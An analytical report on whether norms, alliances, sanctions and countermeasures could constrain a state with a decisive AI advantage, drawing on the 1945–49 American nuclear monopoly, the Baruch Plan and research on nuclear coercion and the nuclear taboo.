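# What could constrain a state with a decisive AI advantage: norms, alliances, sanctions and countermeasures

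## What is a decisive AI advantage, and what could limit a state that has one?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that the state holding it can get its preferred outcomes against all other states and keep that position. Some researchers and officials expect that the first state to control AI systems that outperform people at most or all mental work will be able to overpower the rest. Several American companies are openly trying to build such systems. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The paper defines AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive field.

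The state with a decisive AI advantage would most likely be the United States or China. Other states could try to constrain it by appealing to norms and treaties, forming alliances, imposing sanctions, or turning to countermeasures that range from better network security to nuclear weapons. The leading state might also have placed limits on itself beforehand. Whether any of this would hold it back depends on how large its advantage is, and writers on the subject do not all mean the same thing by "decisive."

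### How large is decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition, which Mateusz quotes in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, covers any superiority, technological or otherwise, that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination." *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition from a forthcoming work by Coates. It requires a state to be able to get its way "across all levers of power" and to keep doing so indefinitely.

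A state that could conquer the world next year and lose control of it a decade later arguably meets Bostrom's definition but certainly not Patell and Guest's. The same is true of a state that would win any war but still has to bargain with others for minerals or chips. Both definitions describe an ability, which a state might have but not use.

Much of the public argument slides between three situations that ought to stay apart.

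In the mildest case, a state's AI models are simply better than anyone else's. It is an open question how much power this lead brings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who want to race for AGI tend to assume that at some level, a state could dominate everyone just one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that there may be no such level, and that a state might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.

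A much stronger state might dominate others only below the nuclear level. It could defeat any other state in a conventional war, break into most networks and outproduce its rivals, but it could not stop a nuclear-armed enemy from destroying its cities. Mateusz gives the example of a United States strong enough to win a war against all of BRICS (the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), though with sizable losses. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector might find this hard to distinguish from a decisive advantage, but the difference would be clear to China or Russia, which could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

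Only an advantage that also defeats nuclear retaliation fits the strict definition. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest note that this requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at the same time. Coates, whose definition they use, thinks that being the only state with powerful AI is unlikely to be enough.

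### The expected routes, and a reason for doubt

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a fairly standard argument for expecting such an advantage from the writings of its proponents, and calls it the "dominance doctrine." On this argument, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer depends on the number and talent of human researchers. If chips or electricity then run short, the systems can help to design faster and more efficient chips. Each advance speeds up the next, so a small initial lead grows until nobody can close it.

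The leader then turns this research capacity to military use. The proponents list new weapons of mass destruction, coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defenses good enough to end mutual assured destruction. Economic growth is another route to military superiority. If robots staff the factories, output could grow explosively, and one proponent imagines thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Patell and Guest add influence operations that manipulate foreign publics and governments. The leader could use these means to stop every other AI program by threat or force, making its position permanent.

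Most of these routes depend on manufacturing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite earlier work by Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that states can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. In their view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, and robotics has progressed slowly. Cyberattack is the exception, because a state can use a better hacking model as soon as the model is trained.

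The main reason for doubt concerns what happens after the weapons exist. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist who studies war, asks in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* what AGI would change, and he thinks its advantages are easy to overstate. He takes no position on whether AGI is coming.

Part of Weisiger's argument is military. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the French and British had seen through it sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. A superhuman planner might have found the same plan, and it would still have been a gamble. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has brought jamming and plain netting in response, so a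 military built around AI would need constant resupply and could fight only as fast as its platforms were replaced. In cyberspace, Weisiger says, no AGI could reliably cross an air gap (the physical separation of a computer from outside networks). That seems a little strong, since the Stuxnet worm got into isolated computers at an Iranian enrichment plant more than fifteen years ago. But he claims only that an AGI couldn't do it reliably, and a disarming attack would have to be reliable.

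The other part is political, and it bears most directly on what could limit a dominant state. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq even though it did not lack military capacity. Nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with states that had no nuclear weapons. Weisiger does not expect AI-generated persuasion to overcome such political limits, because no wording would get citizens or soldiers to act against their core interests. He thinks people's resistance will probably harden once they suspect that agreeable messages are enemy propaganda.

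Weisiger's argument is convincing for aims that need a population to cooperate, such as a new constitution or a lasting friendly government, but much weaker for aims that need nobody's consent. A state that only wants to wreck a rival's data centers, or keep the rival from ever building them, does not have to govern anyone, and this is the use of a decisive advantage that Amadori and colleagues find in the dominance literature. The occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq also became unbearable partly because soldiers died and voters at home grew tired. An occupier with machines for soldiers and automated surveillance of everybody might not tire in the same way. Weisiger's argument therefore implies that an AI advantage is worth less for some purposes, perhaps most, but it does not show that the victims of the remaining purposes would be safe.

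### Who leads at the end of 2026

The United States leads, by months in the quality of its models and by a good deal more in computing power.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. On that index, every frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in April 2026, when it put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months, and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

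*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a very different figure, putting the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both figures could be right. If the best models all score near the top of a test, a few points can separate systems released half a year apart.

Hacking is the most direct of the expected ways to turn a better model into power over others. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American evaluation in July 2026, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. Its successor came out in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that on three simulated networks it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which the American company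 Anthropic had released in June, though neither system completed the hardest network. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used different tests from the July evaluation, so the two results do not establish a trend. They do show that a state whose models score far lower at a given time can be only four months behind, although Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model.

The gap in computing power is larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. They used the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use (286 megawatts), and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill them. They estimated the site's capacity as equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips,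 the usual unit of comparison, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the interval, the Huawei site would have roughly an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Figures for two data centers don't show national totals. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives the most recent national split, with about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, but those figures are from May 2025, which is old for this industry. Counting only domestic sites also understates the computing power Chinese companies can use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that China rents foreign cloud capacity equal to about a million H100s this year and will have 2.8 million by the end of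 2027. This year's figure alone is about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

All this amounts to a lead, but neither country dominates the other, even below the nuclear level. How much a seven-month lead matters depends almost entirely on how much AI speeds up AI research. If progress stays roughly continuous, the rival will have models about as good as the leader's were seven months earlier. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of "mere months could be decisive," as the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote.

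### How a constraint works

A norm is a shared expectation about what states may do, and breaking it harms the violator. The harm is usually indirect, because other governments trust the violator less, refuse it favors, or treat its next promise as worthless. A treaty puts the expectation in writing and can add verification, by which states check that others comply, and enforcement, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe as changing the payoffs so that cheaters lose more. Norms work slowly. Patell and Guest observe that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and a state that expects never to need anyone again has little reason to protect its reputation. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the breach seemed to benefit the country.

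States that could not resist a stronger state alone can form an alliance, pooling their armies, money and industry to offset its power. Scholars of international relations call this balancing. Where military resistance is hopeless or too dangerous, states may try soft balancing, which uses diplomatic, economic or institutional means. The leading state's own allies can also constrain it by refusing it bases, intelligence or parts.

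Sanctions withhold trade, finance or a particular input. They are most effective at a chokepoint, an input that very few suppliers can provide. The foreign cloud services that Chinese companies rent are a likely candidate, since their owners can end the lease. Sanctions work only while the target needs what is withheld, so they stop constraining a leading state once it can make the input itself.

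Countermeasures affect the leading state's capabilities or safety, so they can constrain it even if it doesn't care about its reputation. Some threaten retaliation, in the extreme case with nuclear weapons. Others, such as hardened networks and dispersed forces, reduce what the state could gain from an attack. Sabotage or a strike on data centers could stop the advantage from growing.

### A simple test

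Most of these mechanisms can be described with one comparison. Let G be the value of an act to the leading state, q the probability it assigns to others responding, and C the harm it would suffer if they did. The state refrains when q × C is greater than G.

The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units. They measure nothing real.

| Illustrative case | G | q | C | q × C | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
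| Before the advantage grows | 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | refrains |
| The advantage lowers both q and C | 10 | 0.4 | 15 | 6 | acts |
| Only q falls | 10 | 0.4 | 40 | 16 | refrains |
| Only C falls | 10 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | acts |
| Only G rises | 25 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | acts |

At the start, the expected cost is twice the gain, so the state holds back. Then its AI improves. Others become slightly less willing to respond, perhaps because they fear what the state would do to them, and their response would hurt it much less because it has better defenses and depends on them for less. The expected cost drops to 6 and the state acts. In this example, it acts mainly because C falls. With C at 15, others would have to make a response more than 67 percent likely to deter the state again. If C fell below 10, even a certain response would not deter it.

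As the last row shows, a constraint can fail even when those who impose it have not changed. Patell and Guest call a version of this the power shift problem. If AI multiplies a state's economy, sums of money that look enormous today could seem trivial to that state.

But if C is 1,000, a 2 percent chance of a response is enough to outweigh a gain of 10, which is roughly why a few surviving nuclear missiles might deter. Smaller harms can also add up. A trade embargo with an expected harm of 6 and the loss of an ally with an expected harm of 5 would slightly outweigh that gain together, though neither would alone.

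The test is crude because it treats a government as a single rational decision-maker, and real governments often overestimate or underestimate q. It is still useful because it requires anyone who proposes a constraint to say which of the three quantities the constraint would change, and whether that effect would last as the leading state grew stronger.

A state with a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense gets what it wants against all others, indefinitely, so q × C is smaller than G for any outcome it cares about, whatever the others do. Outside constraints fail against such a state by definition, and no evidence about treaties or embargoes could show otherwise. Outside constraints can work only before the advantage is complete, while a response would still hurt, or when they use something the leader still needs, which means the advantage is not quite complete. The state could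 also be bound from within, by its own laws and officials or by commitments it made earlier and can no longer undo.

How near a state can come to that limit may depend on what it is trying to do. It might be very close when it wants to coerce a small neighbor with no allies, but nowhere near when it wants to disarm a nuclear power or govern a hostile population.

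## Why did the American nuclear monopoly not lead to domination?

The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It also had the world's largest economy, and the war had left its cities intact. These four years are the closest precedent for a decisive AI advantage. During this time, the United States wanted many things from the Soviet Union and got very few of them.

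### A small and unready arsenal

The monopoly was real, but there wasn't much behind it. These are the official totals, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*:

| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

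Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts, from 6 bombs in 1945 to 235 in 1949. By either count, the arsenal was tiny for most of the period.

The arsenal was also barely usable. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the military had few bombs in 1946 and no teams to assemble them, and technical problems threatened to close part of the Hanford plant, which made the plutonium. Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but by official figures the stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

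Many of the people planning for atomic war did not know how few bombs the United States had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan from January 1946 to attack 17 Soviet cities with 98 bombs and keep another 98 in reserve. The country had fewer than ten at the end of that year, and none of the bases in the plan had the pits that crews needed to load them. President Truman learned the true number only in 1947, and one person in the room remembered that he "looked grim and gray." Two years later Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, was still complaining in a speech that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

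### What the United States wanted from Moscow

American officials hoped at first that merely having the bomb would win them concessions. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, advised President Roosevelt in December 1944 to share no atomic information without something real in return, such as freer politics inside the Soviet Union. By June 1945 he was also considering asking for a settlement over Eastern Europe. In September, about to retire, he dropped the idea of a bargain because he saw that Moscow was unlikely to accept one. A few months later James Byrnes, the secretary of state, gave up his hard line and turned to cooperation once he realized that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. By 1948 communist governments loyal to Moscow ruled Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

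The Berlin blockade had a more mixed result. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. It wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a separate West German state or, failing that, to push them out of the city. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones sent to Britain lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic weapons. American and British planes kept West Berlin supplied until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

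The monopoly neither prevented the blockade nor ended it quickly. But Stalin got neither of the things he wanted, and his forces did not shoot down the transport planes. The bomb may be part of the reason, though he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one. If so, it helped the United States keep a position it already held. It did not move the Soviet army out of the countries further east.

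### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Baruch had started from a report produced in March by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and largely drafted by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report argued that inspectors alone could not keep states from cheating. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's nuclear raw materials and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, while states kept their power stations and civilian research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the arrangement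 collapsed, each side would have some on its own territory and nobody would start far ahead.

Baruch kept the authority but left much of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added punishments, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The two sides would have given things up in roughly this order:

1. The Soviet Union would submit to a survey of its nuclear resources. The United States would reveal nothing comparable at this point.
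2. States would hand their dangerous plants and materials to the authority in stages. The United States could go on making bombs through most of this process.
3. The United States would give up its bombs at the end.

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantage was how little the United States knew about Soviet scientific progress and uranium. The plan required the Soviets to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have withdrawn after the first stage having learned a lot and given up almost nothing.

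Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States, the only country with bombs, would thus have disarmed first. Historians believe Moscow made the proposal mainly for propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it. In December ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended its chances of adoption.

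Moscow had several reasons to refuse. The United States and its friends dominated the United Nations, and a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any controlling body to be American in practice. Inspectors might have weakened the Soviet regime simply by moving around the country. They would also have found the mines and plants that an American bomber force would need to hit. This problem seems to me the hardest to negotiate away, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed those sites.

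Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. If Gromyko was right, changing the order of the Baruch Plan's stages would not have made much difference. The Americans were not eager for a deal either. Baruch and his advisers thought they had offered as much as they safely could, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to remain dominant for decades without one. They then spent months fighting over the veto, which hardly mattered because the other states could have gone to war with a country that broke the treaty even if it cast a veto.

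Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved international control, and that only very different circumstances might have. They acknowledge that historians know far less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

### The case for striking first

While the diplomats talked, others, including Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, argued that the United States should use its monopoly before it ended. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) connects this view to the theory of strategic bombing, which held that no defense could stop every bomber, so it made sense to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off.

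Civilians made the case too. The political scientist James Burnham proposed in 1947 that the United States subvert the Soviet state and, if that failed, bomb its military targets. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants destroyed.

The most surprising advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, though accounts differ on what he advocated. David Blitz, who studied the episode, describes Russell as calling for a threat of war as part of a plan for world peace. But a man who heard Russell speak remembered him saying that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that history showed the two powers would then fight sooner or later, and that such a war would be far worse than either world war. As this man remembered it, Russell said the only way to prevent that war was for the United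 States to launch a nuclear attack first.

The argument works only if the later war is close to certain, and that war never came. Russell could not have known in the late 1940s that it wouldn't, but he had enough information to see that he was weighing a certain catastrophe against a predicted one. Stalin might have given in to Eliot's ultimatum, which would have avoided an attack, but if he had refused, Washington would have had to carry out the same attack or admit that it was bluffing.

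### Why Washington declined

An attack on the Soviet Union would have started a war that the United States had no quick way to win. The Soviet Union still had 175 divisions after demobilizing. The Western powers had about 375,000 soldiers occupying Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of the continent for at least a year. They very roughly estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or more people from allied countries, and tens of thousands of American soldiers. Bombing might also have failed to end the Soviet atomic program, because American planners had great difficulty finding targets and the atomic plants were far apart.

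The shortage of bombs only partly explains American restraint. It would have hampered an attack, but it can't have held Truman back in 1946, because he did not know about it then. The stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, yet American policy did not become noticeably bolder. More bombs would have killed more people in Soviet cities but might not have stopped the Soviet army from advancing to the Atlantic.

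Reluctance at home mattered, but it was mostly reluctance to fight another big war. The public wanted its soldiers back, and some officials thought that an unprovoked attack would betray American principles. There was not yet much of a taboo on the bomb itself. In a 1947 poll, a majority thought atomic bombs made war less likely and was also willing to start an atomic war. Members of Congress began to speculate openly about preventive war in early 1950, after the Soviet test had made such a war more dangerous, so principle alone can't explain their earlier silence.

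The government also badly overestimated how long its monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said from November 1945 onward that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed that it lacked good uranium, and he was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, but secrecy rules prevented proper discussion of such doubts. One set of war plans assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Because the monopoly seemed likely to last, there was little to gain from starting a terrible war immediately and little reason to offer Stalin better terms.

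Of these explanations, the Soviet army best accounts for why a preventive war would have been a bad choice, and the wrong forecast best accounts for why so few people in power seriously considered one. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a strike could have become a realistic option if officials had been more alarmed about the Soviet program and had known where to aim. They may be right, but the United States would still have faced the Soviet divisions in Germany.

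### Does nuclear superiority help a state get its way?

The United States might still have dominated through threats alone, without going to war. Political scientists have tried to find out how often nuclear threats work. They distinguish deterrence, which stops an opponent from doing something, from compellence, which makes it do something or give something up. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that believers in nuclear superiority confuse the two and expect weapons suited to deterrence to win concessions too.

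In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) tested whether nuclear weapons make coercion more effective, using more than 200 compellent threats that states backed with military force between 1918 and 2001. They expected nuclear weapons to add little. A demand is persuasive if the challenger can seize what it wants, or can punish a refusal without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons do neither, because using them destroys what the challenger wants and does the challenger serious harm.

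*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports that nuclear-armed states got their way 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. States with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons. The samples are small. Nuclear-armed states succeeded ten times, which implies about fifty attempts, so reclassifying one case would change their rate by two percentage points. The figures are better evidence that nuclear weapons give no large advantage than that they lower a state's chance of getting its way.

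Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached the opposite conclusion. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. Neither side wants a nuclear war, but the side with more weapons would suffer less damage in one, so it can hold out longer as the danger rises. He studied 20 crises, divided into 52 observations by pairing the states involved, and found that the superior side was more likely to win. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he estimates that the superior side is more than ten times as likely as the inferior side to achieve its basic goals.

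The two studies differ largely because they count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann count demands and ask whether the target complied, while Kroenig counts crises and asks who achieved their basic goals, so a state can win by keeping what it already had. The crisis data he uses do not separate deterrence from compellence, according to *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the paper that introduced Sechser's dataset. Sechser and Fuhrmann also compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, while Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons. No such crisis could have happened before August 1949, so his result, even if it is right, does not bear directly on the American monopoly.

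Kroenig's finding that nuclear superiority helps states win crises is also in doubt. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that the superior and inferior sides in his 20 crises won at similar rates, so the effect appears only after statistical adjustment. Higgins's *Survivability Not Superiority* reanalyzes the data, which include each pair of countries twice, once from each side. It finds that superior and inferior states differed so much in other respects that the estimated effect of superiority depended heavily on the choice of model. Winning was much more consistently associated with an assured second-strike capability (the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike) than with having the larger arsenal.

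Sechser and Fuhrmann's success rates have their own weakness, because strong states may ask for more. Suppose a powerful state makes ten demands, each for a province, and succeeds twice, while a weak state makes ten demands for fishing rights and succeeds three times. The weak state has the higher success rate even though the powerful state has gained more. Targets that fear the bomb may also give way before anyone makes a formal threat, and the data leave out those successes.

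Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have neglected this kind of selection. If a crisis builds up slowly, a state that expects to lose can back out early. The pairs of states that remain are evenly matched in capability and commitment, so the size of their arsenals no longer predicts who wins. A large nuclear advantage should help when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target has had no chance to back out. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), reports that about 30 percent of nuclear compellent threats succeeded. Their account seems to me the most useful of the three, and it fits Eastern Europe well, where Stalin stayed even though he knew about the bomb and had plenty of time to leave.

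### What carries over to AI

A weaker rival does not have to match the leader's best weapon to make a war unattractive. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, but it could threaten Western Europe, which the United States cared about. China and Russia can threaten their neighbors today, and they also have nuclear weapons.

An AI agreement is likely to face the same problem as the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what writers on AI have learned from the nuclear case, cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Inspection may be harder for AI, since other states can detect a nuclear test or a missile deployment without permission but may not be able to detect AI development that way.

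The leading state faces the same difficulty. Truman knew that only the United States had the bomb, even when he did not know how few bombs it had. He learned that the monopoly had ended because aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test, although some senior officials still refused to believe it. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect superintelligence. A government might hold a decisive advantage for months without realizing it, and lose it before anyone thought of using it. It might also mistakenly believe it had such an advantage, which would be more dangerous if it acted on that belief.

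The biggest difference from AI is that a bomb does not help anyone build the next one. The American stockpile grew because reactors and factories kept producing, and the Soviet Union could build its own. AI could help build better AI, so a lead could keep growing, as proponents of the dominance doctrine expect. More nuclear weapons also add little once a state can reliably destroy its enemy after being attacked, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. After 1945, waiting brought the end of the American monopoly closer, but a state whose AI lead was widening could grow stronger by waiting and then confront its rivals with a capability they had not planned for. Downes and Glaser expect an advantage to matter in that kind of surprise.

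Even so, a lead may not widen, and its benefits may come slowly. The Modern War Institute essay, citing Ding's work, notes that technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread. Leaks could also help rivals catch up. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to Moscow, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work the review of nuclear analogies covers, expects key AI ideas to escape even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos. Private companies now do most AI research, and they share more of it than the Manhattan Project did. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in four years, which is evidence of how fast a rival can copy the leader, but not of what happens when a technology helps to improve itself.

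## How far have norms and treaties restrained the nuclear powers?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own far fewer than they did in the 1980s. These results have different causes, though many people credit them all to the nuclear regime, meaning the treaties, inspectors, supplier rules and habits that together govern the technology. The regime has mainly restrained states weaker than the ones that run it.

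### Why has nobody used the bomb again?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons largely to a nuclear taboo, a norm so strong that leaders treat these weapons as a separate and unacceptable kind and stop asking whether using one would be advantageous. In her account, the taboo did not exist in August 1945, was forming during the Korean War, restrained American leaders in Vietnam, and hardly needed discussion by the Gulf War of 1991. Peace movements and governments without nuclear weapons promoted it. So did the Soviet Union, which had good reason in the early Cold War to stigmatize a weapon that its rival had more of. If Tannenwald is right, weaker states helped build a norm against using the strongest state's most powerful weapon.

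Some of the best evidence for the taboo comes from leaders who disliked it. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed at a National Security Council meeting that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to go. They would have had little reason to object to it if it had not made the weapons harder to use. Part of the difficulty was how allies would react. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that his government was considering using the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days.

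Fear of retaliation could explain much of the same record. Once the Soviet Union could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, neither superpower needed a taboo to keep it from attacking the other. Retaliation explains less when the enemy has no bomb. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and neither used a nuclear weapon. Scholars who doubt the taboo, such as T. V. Paul, reply that governments also feared setting a precedent. If one state shows that nuclear weapons win wars, others will want them and may someday use them against it. On this view, non-use is a tradition that states follow because it serves their interests, and they could abandon it if it stopped doing so.

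Nuclear weapons may also have been of little use in those wars. In 1967 four scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, studied for the Pentagon how such weapons might work in Vietnam. They found few targets worth a nuclear strike among scattered guerrillas, while American bases and ports would have been excellent targets if the Soviet Union or China had given the other side nuclear weapons. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell's staff calculated that wrecking one Iraqi armored division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Neither episode rules out a taboo, but even a leader with no scruples would probably have chosen not to use nuclear weapons in either war.

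It is also hard to tell whether the norm against using nuclear weapons has restrained Russia in Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Russian officials have repeatedly hinted at using theirs. In the autumn of 2022, the United States warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it did, and Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Europe. Russia did not use them. It may have cared about the norm, but it also needed Chinese trade and did not want a war with NATO.

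### Experiments on the public

Because history offers so few clear cases, researchers have tried to measure the nuclear taboo with surveys. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with a nuclear or a conventional strike, and the researchers varied how likely the conventional strike was to succeed. When both options were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to work, about half preferred the nuclear one. Respondents' aversion to nuclear weapons was weak, and those who still opposed using them were mostly worried about setting a precedent.

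In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated the choice Truman faced in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American warship in response to sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would probably kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. In July 2015, 60 percent of a representative American sample said they would approve of the bomb even if it killed 2 million civilians. An even larger share approved of a conventional bombing raid that would kill 100,000.

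Ordinary polls had suggested that attitudes had changed. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017), 85 percent of Americans approved of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but only 46 percent still thought them right in 2015. Respondents to those polls did not have to choose between the lives of foreign civilians and those of American soldiers. Sagan concluded that the public's support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war."

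In the newest version of the experiment, Americans became more willing to use nuclear weapons as the expected number of American troop deaths rose. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, put the Iran scenario to 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024 and varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. About one in seven preferred a nuclear strike when the story left out troop deaths, and more than a fifth did when the number was 100. At 40,000 deaths, 50 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 35.9 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million.

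These figures are lower than the 60 percent from 2015, but hard to compare with it. Slovic and colleagues asked people which option they preferred, while the 60 percent includes people who preferred to continue the ground war but would go along with the president. Their respondents were also paid online volunteers, recruited to include equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The effect of troop deaths is much better established than any single percentage, since it appeared in both parties and for both sizes of bomb.

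The set of options mattered too. People who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million became more willing to use a nuclear weapon once the smaller strike was offered alongside it. A president's advisers decide which options to present, so they could unintentionally produce the same effect.

A state that fights with machines would have fewer soldiers to save, so these results suggest that its public would feel less pressure to use nuclear weapons, although it would presumably also be readier to go to war.

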